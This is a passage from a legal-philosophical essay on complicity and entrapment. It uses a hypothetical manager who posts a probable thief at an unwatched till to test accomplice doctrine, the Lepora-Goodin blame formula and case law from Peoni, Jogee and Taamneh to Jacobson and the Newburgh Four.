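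In *Complicity* (2014), Stewart imagines a bank clerk who sells a robber the code to the vault. Most legal systems would convict her of the robbery. A legislature could instead make it an offence to give such help whether or not the robber uses the code, or create a separate crime of facilitation. German courts can give a helper at most three quarters of the maximum sentence for the crime, but someone who instigates a crime faces the same range as the person who commits it. In Germany, the manager would therefore risk a longer sentence by coaxing Sam than by helping him.

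### Whether an opportunity counts as help

The help can be slight, and the principal need not know about it. In 1894 the Supreme Court of Alabama considered the case of John Tally, a judge whose brothers-in-law, the Skeltons, had set off to kill a man named Robert Ross. When a relative of Ross's sent a telegram to warn him, Tally telegraphed the operator at the other end and asked him not to deliver it. The Skeltons killed Ross without knowing what Tally had done. The court held that taking away one of Ross's chances to live was enough to make Tally an accomplice, even if Ross would have died anyway.

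So it does not matter that Sam does not know about the manager's part. But the Skeltons had already decided to kill Ross, whereas Sam has no plan to steal when the manager writes the rota. Holding a door open for a burglar is plainly help, and leaving a till unwatched is a little like that. However, every shop that employs a cashier gives him a chance to steal. If that counted as help, only the employer's state of mind would distinguish ordinary staffing from a crime.

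English law may offer another route, because its statute covers anyone who "procures" an offence. In a 1975 case about people who secretly add alcohol to a friend's drink, knowing he will drive home, Lord Widgery said that to procure something is "to produce by endeavour". Procuring requires no agreement or conversation. The definition fits version two, in which the manager sets out to make a theft happen. But procuring also requires a causal link. The friend did not know he was over the limit, whereas Sam knows he is stealing, so the manager can reply that Sam's informed choice broke the link between her rota and the theft.

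She is in a weaker position if she watches him open the drawer. Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, someone is an accomplice if they have a legal duty to prevent an offence, want it to happen and make no proper effort to stop it. A manager whose job includes guarding the takings may have such a duty, but the colleague who sees Sam eyeing the drawer and walks on probably does not.

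Even clear help may not make the helper complicit if they are setting a trap. In *Wilson v. People* (1939), Wilson suspected a man called Pierce of stealing his watch. He boosted Pierce through a window above the door of a drugstore, then telephoned the police while Pierce was inside. The Supreme Court of Colorado overturned Wilson's conviction because a jury could find that he had never meant the store to lose its goods. The manager could use this defence if she planned to stop Sam at the door with the cash in his bag. The defence would be much less convincing if she let him go home and spend the cash.

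### Iago

Some manipulators neither help with a crime nor ask for it. In Kadish's account, a person can be complicit by influencing the principal's decision or by helping him carry it out. Shakespeare's Iago shows how broad the category of influence can be. He provides no weapon and is not in the room when Othello kills his wife, Desdemona, but he has persuaded Othello that she was unfaithful.

In *Othello*, Iago eventually encourages the murder. When Othello asks for poison, Iago tells him to strangle Desdemona in her bed instead. If Iago had only told Othello to watch her and Cassio, and relied on a planted handkerchief to convince him of an affair, hoping that Othello would kill her, he would have influenced Othello's decision without ever mentioning a killing.

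The Supreme Court of California used almost this example in *People v. McCoy* (2001). Othello might be guilty only of manslaughter, because he killed in a passion. The court thought Iago could still be guilty of murder, because he had encouraged the killing and acted with his own malice. So although an accomplice's liability derives from the principal's crime, his guilt can be greater than the principal's. A court might also treat Iago as having caused the death if jealousy left Othello less than fully free, since Othello's act would then be less likely to count as an intervening act.

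Like Iago, but on a smaller scale, the manager in version three tries to change what someone thinks, using her remark about the last cashier to alter Sam's view of stealing. That remark would count as influence even if the posting did not count as help. In version two she says nothing to him, so only the posting could make her an accomplice.

### Purpose or knowledge

Lawyers disagree more about the accomplice's state of mind than about her act. Bazargan-Forward describes three positions. Some lawyers think the crime's success must be her purpose, while others think it is enough that she knows her act will enable the crime. A third group would let the requirement vary with the crime.

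The leading American case for requiring purpose is *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni sold counterfeit notes to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey. All three knew the notes were fake. Prosecutors charged Peoni as an accomplice to Dorsey's possession of them, but the appeal court threw out the conviction. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an accomplice must take part in the venture "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Peoni had his money, and it made no difference to him whether Regno spent the notes or sold them on.

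Two years later, in *Backun v. United States*, another federal appeals court took the opposite view. Backun had sold stolen silverware in New York to a man he knew would take it to other states to sell. Judge John Parker wrote that someone who sells a gun knowing the buyer wants it for a murder would hardly escape conviction by showing he had charged full price. Parker thought people who profit by supplying criminals are helping them, just as partners would be.

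The Model Penal Code adopted Hand's position. Section 2.06 requires "the purpose of promoting or facilitating the commission of the offense". An earlier draft would also have covered people who knowingly gave substantial help, but members of the Institute rejected it, partly because they feared it would harm ordinary trade. A hardware shop that had to refuse every customer with a bad reputation would in effect be doing police work. This argument is stronger for a shop selling screwdrivers than for the gun seller in Parker's example, who knows who will die and could save a life by giving up one sale.

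English law takes a middle position. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator told a lorry driver that his load of coal was nearly four tons over the limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld the Board's conviction for aiding the offence. An accomplice must intend to give the help but need not want the crime. Mr Justice Devlin explained that a person who deliberately sells a gun for a murder can be an accomplice even if he is indifferent to whether the victim lives.

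The manager in version one would probably escape liability under both the purpose test and the knowledge test. She doesn't want a theft, and an 80% estimate is not quite knowledge of one. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows her conduct will have a result only if she is aware that this is "practically certain". Her state of mind is closer to recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk. Kadish asked in *Reckless Complicity* (1997) whether recklessly helping with someone else's crime could ever justify convicting the helper of it. A God with middle knowledge would be certain of the wrongdoing, so under Backun's rule God's defence would have to rest on something other than ignorance.

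Facilitation offences are a compromise. New York's covers someone who believes it probable that she is aiding a person who intends a crime, and who gives that person the "means or opportunity" to commit it. This nearly describes the manager, but the offence covers only help with felonies, and stealing £200 would not be one. It also assumes that the other person already intends the crime. England has a similar offence for people who believe that a crime will be committed and that their act will assist it. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of a crime may not count as believing that it will happen.

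### Foresight as evidence of intention

*Rosemond v. United States* (2014) began with a sale of marijuana in Utah. A buyer punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs, and either Justus Rosemond or another man in the sellers' car fired at him. Prosecutors argued that even if Rosemond had not fired, he was an accomplice to using a gun in a drug crime. The US Supreme Court held that he was an accomplice to that crime only if he had known about the gun early enough to walk away. If he discovered it only when the shooting started, he had not chosen to take part in an armed crime.

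The court held that a person who actively takes part in a crime, knowing its full scope, intends that crime, so the defendant did not have to want a gun at the deal. For active participants, then, knowledge is almost enough to establish intent. The judges expressly left open the case of a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a criminal without caring how he will use it. *Rosemond* therefore did not decide between Hand and Parker in the kind of case where they differ most.

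English courts had meanwhile convicted people of murder on much less than knowledge. If two people committed a crime together and one went on to commit a second, his companion was guilty of the second crime too if he had foreseen that it might happen. *The Contribution of Complicity* explains that the companion was fully liable even if he had contributed nothing to the second crime. A killer is guilty of murder only if he intends to kill or seriously injure someone, but his companion needed only to foresee that he might kill with that intention.

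In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court abandoned the rule that treated an accomplice's foresight as a substitute for intention. Ameen Jogee had stood outside a house in Leicester, shouting encouragement to his friend Mohammed Hirsi, who was inside arguing with Paul Fyfe. Hirsi stabbed Fyfe to death with a kitchen knife. The trial judge told the jury to convict Jogee of murder if he had realized that Hirsi might use the knife to cause serious harm. The Supreme Court said that the law had taken a wrong turn in 1984 by adopting this rule, because foresight is only evidence of intention. At a retrial, the jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter.

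Suppose the jury in the manager's case sees the 80% estimate in Sam's file. Under *Jogee*, they may infer that she intended to help him steal, but they don't have to. They would want to know whether anyone else could have worked that day and whether she told Sam she would count the cash. Taken with the estimate, her refusal of a customer's offer to watch the till would be strong evidence of that intent, while a new lock on the drawer would be evidence against it.

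The court kept one qualification that matters to arrangers, which is that a person can intend something conditionally. Bank robbers may hope that the staff will hand over the money and still intend to shoot if they refuse. Similarly, the manager might prefer Sam to be honest but intend to make use of the theft if it happens. That is not yet an intention to help him steal, though it comes close to one if she chose the posting with both outcomes in mind.

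### Recommendation algorithms

The largest recent case on knowing help involved social media companies. In January 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a US statute that lets victims claim damages from anyone who aids an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". According to Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their sites to recruit and raise money, and that their algorithms recommended ISIS videos to the users most likely to be interested.

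The judges took their framework from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton had lived with a burglar for five years and kept the books for his sales of stolen goods, and a court held her liable for his killing of a doctor during a burglary. To be liable for aiding a wrong, a person must be generally aware of her part in something unlawful and must knowingly and substantially assist it. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so weak evidence of one calls for stronger evidence of the other. Hamilton didn't know about the killing in advance, but she had spent years helping with the burglaries, and violence was a foreseeable risk of them.

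The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim against the companies. The companies knew that ISIS used their sites, but the family had not alleged that the gunman used the sites to plan the attack or that the companies gave ISIS any special treatment. The judges regarded the companies' fault as mostly a failure to remove users, and found that the companies had no duty to remove them. They described the algorithms as part of the sites' infrastructure and as "agnostic" about content, because the algorithms matched any video with any user likely to watch it.

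Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* criticizes this part of the reasoning. An algorithm that chooses a video for a particular person does more than a telephone line. But the algorithm predicted what people would watch, not whether they would attack a nightclub. The manager predicted the wrong itself, and she selected Sam. If she assigned staff to the till in alphabetical order, she would be much more like the companies.

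A law that excuses the indifferent may also reward people for not finding out. Brookings' *The Long Reach of Taamneh* warns that the court's emphasis on passivity may have unexpected consequences. American patent law partly addresses this problem through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats a person as knowing a fact if she believes it is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). Under this doctrine, a manager could not rely on her ignorance if she heard that the security consultant had alarming news about Sam and refused to open the report, but she could if she had never thought of commissioning one.

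### Cox and the courts since

*Cox v. Sony* (2026) raised the same question, but the defendant knew more and had a longer relationship with the wrongdoers. Record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014 saying that its customers were sharing music illegally. Cox's policy was to issue thirteen warnings and penalties before closing an account. According to Ochoa, it closed only 32 accounts for repeated infringement in those two years, and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeal court ordered a new trial on the damages but agreed that Cox was liable, because Cox had kept serving customers it expected to infringe again.

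The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records the vote as 9–0, though two justices gave different reasons. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority of seven that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intends the service for that use, and that knowing what they will do is not enough. A claimant can prove intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither.

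Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have allowed a claim for aiding and abetting as well. She accepted that intention can sometimes be inferred from knowledge, but thought Cox's knowledge was too vague. After three notices about one family's connection, Cox might be sure that somebody would use it to infringe again, without knowing whether it would be a parent, a child or a neighbour with the password. The manager has no such excuse, since her estimate is about Sam. Ochoa prefers Sotomayor's approach and criticizes the majority for treating a service like a product. Someone who sells a video recorder has no further dealings with the buyer, whereas Cox could have ended its service at any time.

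Lower courts have already found limits to the ruling. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two early decisions, both made before trial, when judges assume the claimant's allegations are true. In one, authors accused the chipmaker NVIDIA of giving customers scripts that downloaded a data set containing pirated books. The judge let the claim proceed because those scripts might have had no lawful use, even if the software package around them had many. In the other, a photographer had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about his pictures and said it ignored them. The judge distinguished Cox because that company had at least tried to discourage its customers from infringing. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Thomas's two categories, because ignoring a notice neither encourages infringement nor tailors a service to it.

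Claims about terrorism have divided the courts too. In 2025 a federal appeal court in New York dismissed a claim against three banks over attacks in Afghanistan. Chambers' *Aiding and Abetting Under JASTA After Twitter* reads the decision as protecting normal banking even when a bank knows that someone is misusing its services. But in January 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals in Washington (2026), reconsidering a case in light of *Taamneh*, let a claim proceed against medical companies accused of paying the Iraqi militia Jaysh al-Mahdi. Skadden's *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act* (2026) quotes the court's view that the closer the connection between the help and the attack, the less evidence of culpability is needed. This suits the manager's case better than a fixed rule does, because a rota that puts one man at one till connects the manager's help to the wrongdoing about as closely as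 possible.

Freshfields reports that courts have disagreed since *Taamneh* about whether a claimant must show that the defendant intended the attack to succeed. A Supreme Court case against the technology company Cisco raised the question of whether liability for aiding human rights abuses abroad requires purpose or only knowledge. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026), the court held in June 2026 that the statutes allowed no such claims. It therefore did not need to choose between the two.

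### Lepora and Goodin's scale

A criminal court must either convict or acquit, but moral blame comes in degrees. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin proposed a way to grade it. In simplified form, their formula is:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the accomplice's responsibility for her own act, which depends on how voluntary it was and whether she knew both that it would contribute to the principal's act and that the principal's act was wrong. B is how bad the principal's act is, C is how much she contributed to it, and S is how far she shared the principal's purpose. Because R multiplies everything else, someone who acts under complete compulsion or in complete ignorance is not to blame. S is added separately, so someone who shares the purpose can be to blame even if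 she contributed almost nothing.

In the till example, suppose that stealing £200 has a badness of 10 and that C, the manager's contribution, is 0.75, as calculated earlier. In version one, she has nobody else to post and would otherwise have to close the till, so her act is less than fully voluntary and R might be 0.6. In version two, R is 1. She wants Sam to take the money but not to keep it, so she shares half of his purpose and S is 5 out of 10. In version three, suppose that the coaxing raises the chance of theft from 80% to 90%, which makes C 0.85.

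| | R | B | C | S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version one | 0.6 | 10 | 0.75 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Version two | 1 | 10 | 0.75 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Version three | 1 | 10 | 0.85 | 5 | 13.5 |

These inputs are invented, and someone who thinks purpose matters less could halve S, which would bring versions one and two closer together. S must also be scaled to the wrong, or sharing the purpose of a petty theft would count as much as sharing the purpose of a murder. Still, the arithmetic shows which judgments depend on which facts. Coaxing adds little here because Sam was already likely to steal. If he had been only 20% likely to steal without coaxing, it would account for most of the manager's contribution.

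The formula also covers the possibility that the deputy would have posted Sam anyway, which cut the manager's contribution to 0.0375. Her blame in version two falls to about 5.4, nearly all of it for her purpose, while in version one it falls almost to zero. Lepora and Goodin would dispute the second result, because they ask whether a contribution could have been necessary, not whether it was. Bazargan-Forward's example of a fund for hiring an assassin shows why. Hundreds of criminals give small sums, which add up to far more than the villain needs, and one donor's money is never spent. He gave it so that someone would die, and although it made no difference, it might have.

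### Wrongs that the law lets pass

The formula ranks some cases differently from the law. Suppose that in version one the manager expects Sam to beat up a customer but doesn't want him to, and that the beating has a badness of 100. With the other numbers unchanged, her blame is 0.6 × 100 × 0.75 = 45, more than three times her blame for the theft she planned in version two. A court that followed *Peoni* would acquit her of the beating but might convict her of the theft, if it accepted that the posting was help.

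That can be a sensible way to run criminal courts, because an accomplice may face the same sentence as the principal, and knowledge is easy to allege against anyone who deals with the public. Neither reason shows that the acquitted manager did nothing wrong. A friend deciding whether to trust her again can judge her as something between an assailant and an innocent person, and can consider how easily she could have closed the shop or kept Sam in the stockroom.

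A high score also doesn't show that the arranger should have acted differently. Lepora and Goodin mean it to measure only what counts against an act, and other considerations may outweigh that. They discuss the aid agencies that fed Rwandan refugees in Zaire after the genocide of 1994. Men who had organized the killing controlled the camps and took some of the food for their fighters. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left in protest, while others stayed because hundreds of thousands of people depended on them. On Lepora and Goodin's view, those who stayed could be complicit and still be right to stay. The manager of the flooded pharmacy can likewise claim to have acted rightly, even if complicit in Sam's theft.

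The calculation leaves out Sam's own complaint against the manager. B measures how badly Sam treats the owner, and C measures the manager's share in bringing that about. If she also wronged Sam by setting him up to become a thief, she committed that wrong herself, and her guilt for it does not depend on a principal wrongdoer.

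## How entrapment law tests the offender and the police

Police officers who set up crimes are rarely accomplices to them, because they do not mean the crimes to succeed, just as Wilson did not when he boosted Pierce through the drugstore window. Courts deal with stings mainly through entrapment law, which is chiefly concerned with what should happen to the person set up.

### The definition

According to Hill and colleagues, legal entrapment to commit a crime occurs when five conditions hold:

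1. A law-enforcement officer, or someone acting for one, plans that a person will do a certain act.
2. The act is a type of crime.
3. The officer procures the act by asking for it, persuading the person or inciting him.
4. The officer intends there to be evidence that could link the act to that person.
5. The officer intends that this will enable somebody to prosecute or expose the person.

"Procure" has a narrower meaning here than in the English law of complicity, where it covers secretly adding alcohol to a driver's drink. An entrapper has to influence the person's will by communicating with him. An officer who hands over counterfeiting equipment without suggesting that anyone use it has not procured a forgery.

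Some earlier definitions required the officer to arrest the person, or to be in a position to watch the crime. Hill and colleagues give a counterexample in which an officer talks someone into a crime, has a car accident on the way to observe it and arrives an hour late. Fibres from the offender's clothes, caught on a screw, still identify him. This is surely entrapment, although nobody saw the crime. They also count it as entrapment when a corrupt officer sets up a crime so that he can blackmail the offender. But they exclude the case of an officer who talks a colleague into joining a protection racket without wanting to expose him. On their view, the trap is the power that the evidence gives the officer over the offender, and this officer does not want that power.

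The definition does not require that the person would otherwise have stayed honest. The officer has still entrapped the person even if a professional criminal was about to make the same proposal and ran off when he saw the officer coming. American courts use the word more narrowly. They acquit defendants who prove entrapment, so they need a way to decide who deserves an acquittal.

Lawyers call a test of the defendant's readiness to commit the crime "subjective" and a test of police conduct "objective". Hill and colleagues quote the legal scholar Andrew Carlon, who noticed that both tests involve a hypothetical question. Under the subjective test, a court that has found that the police induced the crime asks whether this defendant would have committed it without their encouragement. Under the objective test, the court asks whether someone who was not predisposed would have committed it with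 their encouragement.

### From Sorrells to Hampton

American federal courts use the subjective test. It began with *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), a case from the years when selling alcohol was a crime. An undercover agent visited Sorrells at home in North Carolina and learned that they had served in the same army division in the First World War. The agent asked him for whisky several times, saying that one old soldier would do this for another, until Sorrells fetched half a gallon. The trial judge would not let the jury consider entrapment, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

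Chief Justice Hughes reasoned that Congress could not have meant its law to cover otherwise innocent people whom officers had lured into crime in order to punish them. Prosecutors could therefore answer a claim of entrapment by showing that the defendant was not otherwise innocent. Justice Roberts thought the defendant's character was irrelevant, and wanted courts to refuse to try any crime that government agents had instigated.

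A year later Judge Learned Hand, who went on to decide *Peoni*, listed three ways to prove predisposition, the readiness to commit an offence that existed before the officers' approach. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Cromitie (Williams)* (2013) explains that federal judges in New York still use the list. Prosecutors can show that the defendant was already committing similar crimes, had already planned to commit one, or agreed readily when asked.

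In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informer met Sherman at a doctor's office where both were being treated for drug addiction. The informer said his treatment was failing and begged Sherman to find him drugs. Sherman refused at first, then gave in and shared several purchases with him. Sherman had a nine-year-old conviction for selling drugs and a five-year-old conviction for possession, but the Supreme Court held that these did not prove he was ready to sell when the informer approached him. Chief Justice Warren said that officers may set traps for the "unwary criminal" but not for the "unwary innocent". Justice Frankfurter agreed with the result but preferred Roberts's approach, reasoning that police conduct that is intolerable towards a first offender is just as intolerable when the target has a record.

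The court's later decisions went against Frankfurter. In *United States v. Russell* (1973), an undercover agent supplied a scarce chemical to men who were already making methamphetamine, in return for half of what they produced. The court upheld Russell's conviction by five votes to four because he was predisposed to commit the crime, but left open whether police conduct might one day be outrageous enough to bar a prosecution. In *Hampton v. United States* (1976), the defendant said he had sold government agents heroin that a government informer had supplied. The court upheld his conviction too, and after that a predisposed defendant could hardly ever defend himself by objecting to what the police had done.

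### Twenty-six months of letters

In February 1984, Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old veteran who farmed in Nebraska and supported his elderly father, ordered two magazines from a Californian bookshop (*Jacobson v. United States*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1992). They contained photographs of naked boys, some not yet in their teens, though he testified that he had expected men of 18 or over. The magazines were legal when he received them. Three months later, Congress made it a crime to receive sexually explicit pictures of children by post, and postal inspectors found his name on the bookshop's mailing list.

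In January 1985 an inspector wrote to Jacobson as the "American Hedonist Society", enclosing a questionnaire about his sexual tastes. Jacobson joined, and recorded some enjoyment of material about preteen sex, but said he opposed paedophilia. In 1986 he received a letter in the name of a fictitious research company, and then one from a fictitious lobbying group that claimed to campaign against laws on sexual behaviour and said it would raise money through a catalogue. An inspector then became his pen pal under the name Carl Long and used "mirroring", professing whatever interests Jacobson professed. Jacobson told him he liked men in their late teens and early twenties, and stopped writing after two letters.

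By March 1987 the government still had no evidence that he had ever deliberately possessed child pornography. The customs service then sent him a brochure offering it, and he placed an order that nobody filled. The Postal Service, posing as a foreign trading company, wrote to him complaining about censorship, assured him that officials could not open his mail without a judge's permission, and asked him to sign a statement that he was not an undercover officer. He signed, received a catalogue and ordered a magazine. Officers delivered a photocopy and arrested him. In his house they found the two original magazines and the government's own mailings, but nothing else to suggest that he collected such material.

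A jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court overturned the verdict by five votes to four. The government admitted inducing the crime, so only his predisposition was in dispute. Justice White wrote that prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Jacobson was disposed to commit the crime before government agents first approached him. He was ready to break the law by 1987, but 26 months of letters might have made him so. His purchase in 1984 was weak evidence of a disposition to break the law, because most people obey a law even if they dislike it. White added that if agents had simply offered him the magazine at the start and he had promptly accepted, the defence would probably have failed.

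Justice O'Connor, dissenting, pointed out that Jacobson had received only two offers of illegal material, had accepted both, and could have thrown the letters away. She thought earlier cases had required the defendant to be ready to commit the crime before officers suggested it, not before they first contacted him. She worried that a bribe-taker would now claim that hearing about the money had created his greed. As she said, nobody put Jacobson under much pressure, but the prosecution had to prove what he would have done without the letters, and his orders showed only what he did after receiving them.

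The U.S. Department of Justice describes entrapment as generally a question for the jury, and *Jacobson* as a case where the evidence was too weak to go to a jury. The decision does not require an acquittal in every case of this kind.

### Ready in which circumstances?

Whether someone was predisposed depends on what he would have done if the police had not approached him. This is a counterfactual, like those Molinists believe God knows, and a jury has to judge it from evidence.

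The claim that a person was ready to offend is empty unless the circumstances are specified. Everyone who gives in to an officer was ready to give in to that officer, with that offer, on that day. If that readiness were enough, nobody could ever prove entrapment. The test has to concern how the person would behave across a range of ordinary circumstances, in which criminals rather than police make the usual kinds of offers.

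A defendant's prompt "yes" to the government's offer is weaker evidence of a prior inclination to commit the crime than it seems. The Second Circuit concedes in a footnote that this answer could come from someone who has wanted to commit such a crime for years or from someone who has never thought of it before. The judges suggest that juries convict the defendants they believe would have given a real criminal the same answer.

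The more officers offer someone to commit a crime, the less an acceptance shows that the person was predisposed to commit it. Suppose officers approach a hundred people, ten of whom are predisposed. If the offer is ordinary, nine of those ten accept, and so do two of the other ninety, so nine of the eleven who accept (82%) were predisposed. If the officers instead offer a fortune, all ten accept, along with thirty of the others, so only ten of the forty who accept (25%) were predisposed.

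The choice of range can also decide the verdict. Suppose the manager is an undercover officer who coaxes Sam to steal, as in version three. Before any coaxing, Sam had an 80% chance of stealing on a shift at an unwatched till and a 5% chance on any other shift. If one in ten shifts in an ordinary shop job is at an unwatched till, his average chance of stealing per shift is (0.1 × 0.80) + (0.9 × 0.05) = 12.5%. If half the shifts are at an unwatched till, it is 42.5%. Sam looks far more predisposed in the second calculation, though his character is the same in both.

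A willing person may also lack the means to commit a crime. In *United States v. Hollingsworth* (1994), a customs agent proposed money laundering to an orthodontist and a farmer who were trying, and failing, to become international financiers. The federal appeals court in Chicago held, by six votes to five, that the agent had entrapped them. McAdams, a legal scholar, explains that Chief Judge Richard Posner read *Jacobson* to require that defendants be in a position to commit the crime as well as willing, and these two were unlikely ever to meet a real criminal with money to launder.

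Posner's addition separates the chance that a person would accept a criminal's offer from the chance that he would ever receive one. If someone would accept 90% of offers but has only a 0.1% chance of receiving one, police who make him an offer raise the chance of a crime from 0.09% to 90%. Before the police approached him, he was much less dangerous than an active money launderer, though he may be no better a person.

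### Keathley's sting

Keathley compared the Molinist God to police who run a lawful sting, and a God who determines people's choices to police who entrap by implanting the intent. This distinction is close to the subjective test and raises the same difficulty about circumstances.

If Peter was ready to sin just because he would deny Jesus in the exact circumstances he faced, then Jacobson and Sherman were ready too, and the comparison with a lawful sting would excuse the inspectors and the informer who entrapped them along with God. If readiness instead depends on how someone behaves in a range of ordinary circumstances, it varies from sinner to sinner. Judas looks predisposed, because John's gospel says that he stole from the disciples' purse, and in Matthew's he goes to the priests and asks what they will pay. There is a good case that Peter was an unwary innocent, since he had left his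 work to follow Jesus and denied him on one terrifying night.

*Jacobson* makes the comparison harder still. Police meet a suspect whose character formed without them, so a court can ask what he was like before they arrived. Peter's life had no such period, because on the Molinist view God chose every situation in which his character developed. Keathley can answer that Peter formed his character through his own free choices. But Jacobson also chose freely when he answered the letters, and the Supreme Court still would not let prosecutors rely on a readiness to offend that the letters might have created.

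A more basic problem is that a court applying the subjective test judges the suspect's guilt, not the officers' conduct. Suppose an undercover officer gives a predisposed man a real bomb, knowing he will use it, and it kills people in a synagogue. The man's predisposition would defeat his entrapment claim, but it would not excuse the officer. Police can usually justify stings partly because they make sure nobody gets hurt, by supplying fake bombs or seizing the drugs, whereas the betrayal in the gospels leads to a death.

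Police also run stings because they do not know who is ready to commit a crime. A God with middle knowledge would know this without a test. God might still have arranged the test to show the sinner his own weakness, as Peter discovered his when the cock crowed, but that reason is unrelated to entrapment law.

Keathley's analogy supports only Turner's narrower point about sinners' guilt, which Molinists can explain more easily than determinists can. God does not entrap Peter in Hill and colleagues' sense either, because God never urges him to lie. But the manager in version two never urges Sam to steal, and that does not clear her of blame.

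### Tests of police conduct

The American Law Institute sided with Roberts and Frankfurter. Under section 2.13 of its Model Penal Code, an officer who encourages an offence to get evidence of it commits entrapment if he knowingly lies to make the person believe that the conduct is legal, or uses methods that create a substantial risk that people who are not ready to commit such an offence will commit it. A judge decides the question without the jury, and acquits a defendant who proves entrapment on the balance of probabilities. The defence is not available to someone charged with injuring or threatening a person other than the entrapper.

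Under this rule the defendant's record is irrelevant. That protects people with old convictions, whom officers might otherwise pursue without limit, but it also lets a full-time drug dealer go free if the officer's methods would have tempted an honest person. This rule, too, relies on a counterfactual, because a judge has to estimate how people who are not ready to offend would respond. If the manager were an officer, a judge applying the code would have to estimate how many ordinary cashiers would steal after hearing that nobody counts the cash, then decide whether, say, three in a hundred was a substantial risk.

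The Supreme Court of Canada added a limit on whom the police may approach. In *R v Mack* (1988), an informer visited a former drug user repeatedly over six months, persisted after he refused, and threatened him. An undercover officer then showed him $50,000 in cash. The court held that police may offer someone an opportunity to commit a crime only if they reasonably suspect that he is already engaged in criminal activity, or if they are making a genuine inquiry. Even then, they may not induce the crime. In *R v Barnes* (1991), the court accepted that an officer could ask a stranger for drugs in a part of Vancouver where the police reasonably suspected dealing, even if they had no reasonable suspicion of the stranger himself.

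The manager's 80% estimate would not satisfy *Mack* on its own, because it is a prediction of what Sam would do at a particular till and gives no reason to suspect that he is stealing now. The FBI's 1980 guidelines, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Jacobson*, were more permissive. They let agents offer an inducement if there was a reasonable indication that the target "is likely to engage" in similar crime. An arranger with a good enough prediction could meet that standard before the target had done anything wrong.

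The remedy in Canada is a stay, an order that stops the prosecution. A judge normally considers it only after the court has found the accused guilty. A stay fits the reasoning in *Mack* better than an acquittal would, because the judges thought that the accused had committed the crime but that the state should not benefit from its part in it.

England also uses a stay. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords decided two cases together. In the first, an undercover officer got Looseley's number from someone in a pub and phoned him to ask for heroin, which Looseley readily supplied. In the second, officers won a man's goodwill by selling him cheap cigarettes, then repeatedly asked him for heroin, although he told them he was not really into it. The Lords upheld Looseley's conviction and approved the stay the trial judge had granted the other man. Lord Nicholls suggested asking whether the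 police had done no more than present the defendant with an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit a crime, by behaving as an ordinary customer might.

That standard would usually allow a trap like the one in version two. In 1993 an English court had upheld the convictions of two men who tried to steal from an unlocked van where police had left cartons of dummy cigarettes. Thieves also find unlocked vans that police haven't planted. The coaxing in version three is harder to defend, although a dishonest colleague might say the same things to Sam. It would also matter whether the officer had to repeat them.

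The European Court of Human Rights treats entrapment as a breach of the right to a fair trial. In *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal* (1998), two plain-clothes officers looking for a heroin dealer heard about Teixeira de Castro from an acquaintance of his. He had no criminal record and no drugs at home. They showed him a bundle of banknotes, and he bought heroin from someone else to sell to them. A Portuguese court sentenced him to six years in prison. The European Court found that the officers had gone beyond investigating in an "essentially passive" way, and that his trial had been unfair from the outset. It could not quash the conviction, but it ordered Portugal to pay him compensation. Hill and colleagues note that countries have settled on three main remedies for entrapment: a defence, a stay of proceedings and the exclusion of evidence.

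### The Newburgh Four

The case of James Cromitie shows how much the subjective test can permit. In 2008 the FBI sent a paid informer, Shahed Hussain, to a mosque in Newburgh, New York, where he posed as a rich Pakistani businessman. Cromitie worked nights at Walmart for less than $14,000 a year and had convictions for petty drug offences. He introduced himself to Hussain in the car park. Hussain testified that at this first meeting Cromitie said he wanted to die a martyr and "do something to America".

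Over the following months Cromitie made violent and antisemitic remarks, boasted of crimes and talked about targets, usually when Hussain raised the subject. Then he dropped out of contact for six weeks. On 5 April 2009, short of money, he called Hussain, who reminded him of an offer of $250,000, more than seventeen years of his Walmart pay. Cromitie agreed to a meeting and, with help from one of his recruits, brought in three lookouts, David Williams, Onta Williams and Laguerre Payen. On 20 May he put fake bombs supplied by the FBI in cars outside two buildings in the Bronx, and agents arrested all four men. A jury convicted them after deliberating for eight days.

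On appeal, all three judges agreed that Hussain had induced Cromitie. Cromitie had no history of similar crimes and had not agreed readily, so prosecutors had to rely on the remaining item on Hand's list, an already formed design. The majority held that in terrorism cases this could be a "rather generalized idea or intent to inflict harm" on the United States. They reasoned that people whom al-Qaeda might recruit usually have no target in mind but are willing to listen to someone who does, and that the worshippers in the Bronx were lucky that the person who approached Cromitie worked for the government.

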